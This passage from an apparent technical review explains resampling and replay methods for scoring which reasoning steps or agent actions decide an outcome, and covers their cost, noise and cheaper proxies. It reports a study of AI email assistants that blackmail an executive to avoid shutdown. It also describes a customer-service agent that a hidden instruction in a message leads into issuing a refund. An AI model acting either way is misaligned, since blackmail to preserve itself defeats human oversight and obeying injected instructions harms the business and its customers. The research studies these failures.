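For the comparison, let P(x) be the share of rollouts without the sentence that give answer x, and Q(x) the share with it. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

importance = sum over x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

If a sentence raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80% and only one wrong answer is possible, its score is 0.38. Unlike an HXP score, this score has no sign, so a sentence that lowers the share of correct answers can score as high as one that raises it. It also weights the alternatives by how often the model writes them, whereas HXP weights them equally.

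The main tests used a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or calculated. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

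In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because it counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 the model suggests converting the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, doesn't detect this sentence's effect because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to.

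### What one trace costs

The rollouts that start after one sentence are also the rollouts that start before the next, so each cut between sentences needs only one set of 100. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and a rollout from a typical cut generates about half that many tokens. Scoring every sentence of one trace therefore takes roughly 144 × 100 × 2,100 tokens, or 30 million, about 7,200 times as many as the trace contains.

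This estimate assumes that the program reuses the text before the cut. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives the total compute for K rollouts as C₁ + K × C₂ with reuse and K × (C₁ + C₂) without it, where C₁ is the compute needed to generate the text before the cut and C₂ the compute for the text after it. For a cut in the middle of a trace, reuse roughly halves the compute when K is large.

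Even with this much computation, the scores are rough. With 100 rollouts, an estimated probability can easily be off by 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the error to 0.05 requires 738 rollouts, which would take more than 200 million tokens per trace. Filtering out similar sentences makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer samples, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten different alternatives remain. Sampling noise also raises the scores of sentences that have no effect, because the divergence can't be negative.

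Resampling is still the reference for methods that use less compute, because it changes the step and observes the outcome, and because its error shrinks predictably with more rollouts. But its scores are noisy, so other methods can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimate the best agreement that could reasonably be expected, called the noise ceiling, by splitting their rollouts in half and checking how well one half predicts the other. None of the comparisons with exact HXP scores needed a noise ceiling, because exact scores have no sampling noise.

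### When the model restores what was removed

A model often returns to an idea after a researcher has removed the sentence that introduced it. Suppose 90% of rollouts with a sentence that states a certain plan end in a harmful action. Without the sentence, the plan reappears in 80% of rollouts. Of these, 90% end in the harmful action, compared with 30% of the rest. The overall rate only falls to 78%, so removing the sentence seems to matter little, even though the harmful action is much rarer when the plan does not reappear.

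In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects. They define an idea's resilience as the number of times a program has to resample before the idea stays out of the trace. They then recompute the importance score using only rollouts in which the idea never returns. They applied this method to four models in a fictional test where a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that the executive is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

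Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four resampling attempts and had almost no effect on the outcome, with scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had a larger effect. The ordinary score had shown little difference between kinds of sentences. Macar and colleagues don't regard the small effect as proof that self-preservation played no role, since they analyzed only the text.

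The new score also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the removed sentence. Almost any trace that ends in blackmail will mention the affair somewhere, so rollouts that never mention it will contain little blackmail, even if the removed sentence had no effect.

Macar and colleagues also found that, to have a large effect, a replacement sentence has to be one the model might have written. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail changed little, and the model often ignored them. Sentences with the same meaning taken from the model's own rollouts had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

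Redundancy is a problem in mathematics too, as it was with the robot's five button presses. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step often does little because the model can recover the answer from the others. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a program corrupted one step at a time and let the model continue. After the program pruned the dispensable steps from ten traces, the average necessity of the remaining steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88. Du and colleagues add that a logically necessary step can still score 0 if the model would nearly always have written it anyway.

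### How well cheaper indicators agree

Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Bogdan and colleagues found parts of the model, which they call receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Reading these weights takes far less computation than resampling. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed.

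| Cheaper indicator | Rank correlation with resampled effects on later sentences |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Blocking attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking attention, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations for blocking substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The methods do agree to some extent, since the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 for blocking. But a correlation of 0.22 is far too weak to pick out the most important sentence in a trace. Without a noise ceiling, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the rollouts.

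Reading the text is also a poor way to tell which steps matter. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per step and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in the traces of the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Steps that look alike can have very different effects. In one trace, a sentence about checking for an error had no effect, while a later sentence about the same thing raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

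Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the consequential steps, and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with chance at about 0.02. On problems like those used to train the other judges, the best untrained judge reached only a ninth of the noise ceiling. Judges trained on rollout results scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with correct answers, although the ceiling was similar for both, at about 0.6. They may have scored higher on wrong answers partly because the decisive step in those traces is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

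A model's internal activations might contain more information than its text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used rollouts to find the step after which a trace almost never recovered. They trained small networks, called probes, to find the same step from the activations. In ten runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, no probe beat a rule that uses only the trace's length to pick a step near the end. The labels came from as few as four rollouts for each point where a trace was cut, so noise may have hidden some of what the probes had learned.

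Their search with rollouts was more successful, finding the step to within two places in 80.4% of cases with an average of only 6.6 cuts per trace. The 80.4% figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the same rollouts had supplied the correct answers, but the result suggests that finding one decisive failure doesn't require resampling every sentence.

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used resampled results to train a model to predict how removing part of a prompt would change the answer. The model was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same traces, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their computation. Making the training labels took ten runs of each prompt and ten more of each altered version. Nobody has shown that this approach works as well for predicting the effect of removing a reasoning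 step.

### Finding the decisive error in an agent's run

When an agent with tools fails, a developer wants to know which step to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and issues the refund. The error is in the decision, although the damage occurs only when the agent makes the final call.

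Many tools ask a language model to read the log and name the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. According to Shah, the best language-model judges find the right step on it only about 14% of the time. Replay also avoids a bias that He, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, where judges systematically moved the blame when they could see what happened after a step.

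*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run and reruns the rest of the task to see whether it now succeeds. It found a small repair for 42.7% of failed runs, although it checked some of these by predicting the outcome instead of rerunning the task. This percentage measures how often the program finds a repair, not how often it identifies the original error. A good enough replacement late in the run could rescue a task that had gone wrong much earlier.

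Shah's method resamples a step from the agent's policy, reruns everything after it, and compares the results with the recorded outcome. This can make an early step with no effect look decisive, because the rerun also resamples the later step that mattered. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, illustrates this with a chain of four choices, each 0 or 1. The first and third have no effect. The second retrieves information, and the fourth, a tool call, copies the second with probability 0.9. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth, both of which were 1 in the recorded run.

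| Step | Fresh draws, against the recorded outcome | Original draws, against the recorded outcome | Fresh draws, step redrawn against step kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no effect | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Third, no effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first two columns of numbers are Mahale's. When later steps are redrawn, the useless first step scores exactly the same as the retrieval. Shah's remedy blames the latest step with a clear effect, where the outcome was settled. In 60 runs of this chain, that rule always selected the tool call. Mahale's alternative, a strict counterfactual that keeps the original chance draws for later steps, selected the retrieval in 52 of them. But in about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved information, and the retrieval then scores exactly 0 even though it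 influenced the outcome.

The last column, calculated from the same probabilities, compares rollouts with and without the step, as Bogdan and colleagues do for sentences. The useless steps score 0 here too, and the retrieval still has an effect of 0.45 even in the runs where the tool call reverses it. This comparison doesn't need the original random draws, so it can be used even when the company hosting the language model can't reproduce them.

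Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility for failures that require two errors together. In a small artificial problem with a known answer, the two faulty steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial problems of this kind, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

### What replay costs for real agents

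He et al. replayed a coding agent that had to find the files relevant to a bug. They ran eight rollouts from each of 190 points in 38 tasks. The 1,901 replays took 12.7 hours, or 24 seconds each. The effects of single steps were too weak to locate, which isn't surprising, since eight rollouts can leave a probability uncertain by as much as 0.35. At the same speed, 738 rollouts would take about five hours per point.

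Many runs may also contain few decisive steps. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing a reasoning trace with starting afresh on the same total budget. Continuing from some point in the trace did better than starting afresh in only 1 of 178 test conditions.

A single replay takes much less computation but gives only weak evidence that a choice affected the outcome. In one example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, a coding agent opened a test file and fixed a bug, but failed in a replay where it opened the documentation. The choice therefore received the highest possible score, 1. If the agent had a 50% chance of success after either choice, the original run would still succeed and the replay fail in one pair out of four. The paper warns against treating such a pair as proof of cause.

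Some estimates that take less computation than replay agree with it fairly well. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to predict how much it matters to keep each tool's output in an agent's working memory. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with measured effects, included 82% of the three most important tools, and had the right sign 84% of the time. Each measured effect came from only three pairs of replays. But in *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a document's apparent usefulness didn't predict what happened when a program deleted it from a search agent's results and replayed the rest of the run.

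To get failures with known causes, researchers can insert an error into a successful run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 labeled errors. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, with 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error. A judge could find the step just by seeing where the reasoning stops.

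Replay also depends on restoring the agent's surroundings correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored them, and ran the same scripted actions. The saved data were identical, but the restored runs differed from the original in 9 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 states at a 20% rate. They differed because the program hadn't saved its position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. Five restored copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The final results never differed in this test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay method for language-model agents that reports how closely its restored runs match the original.
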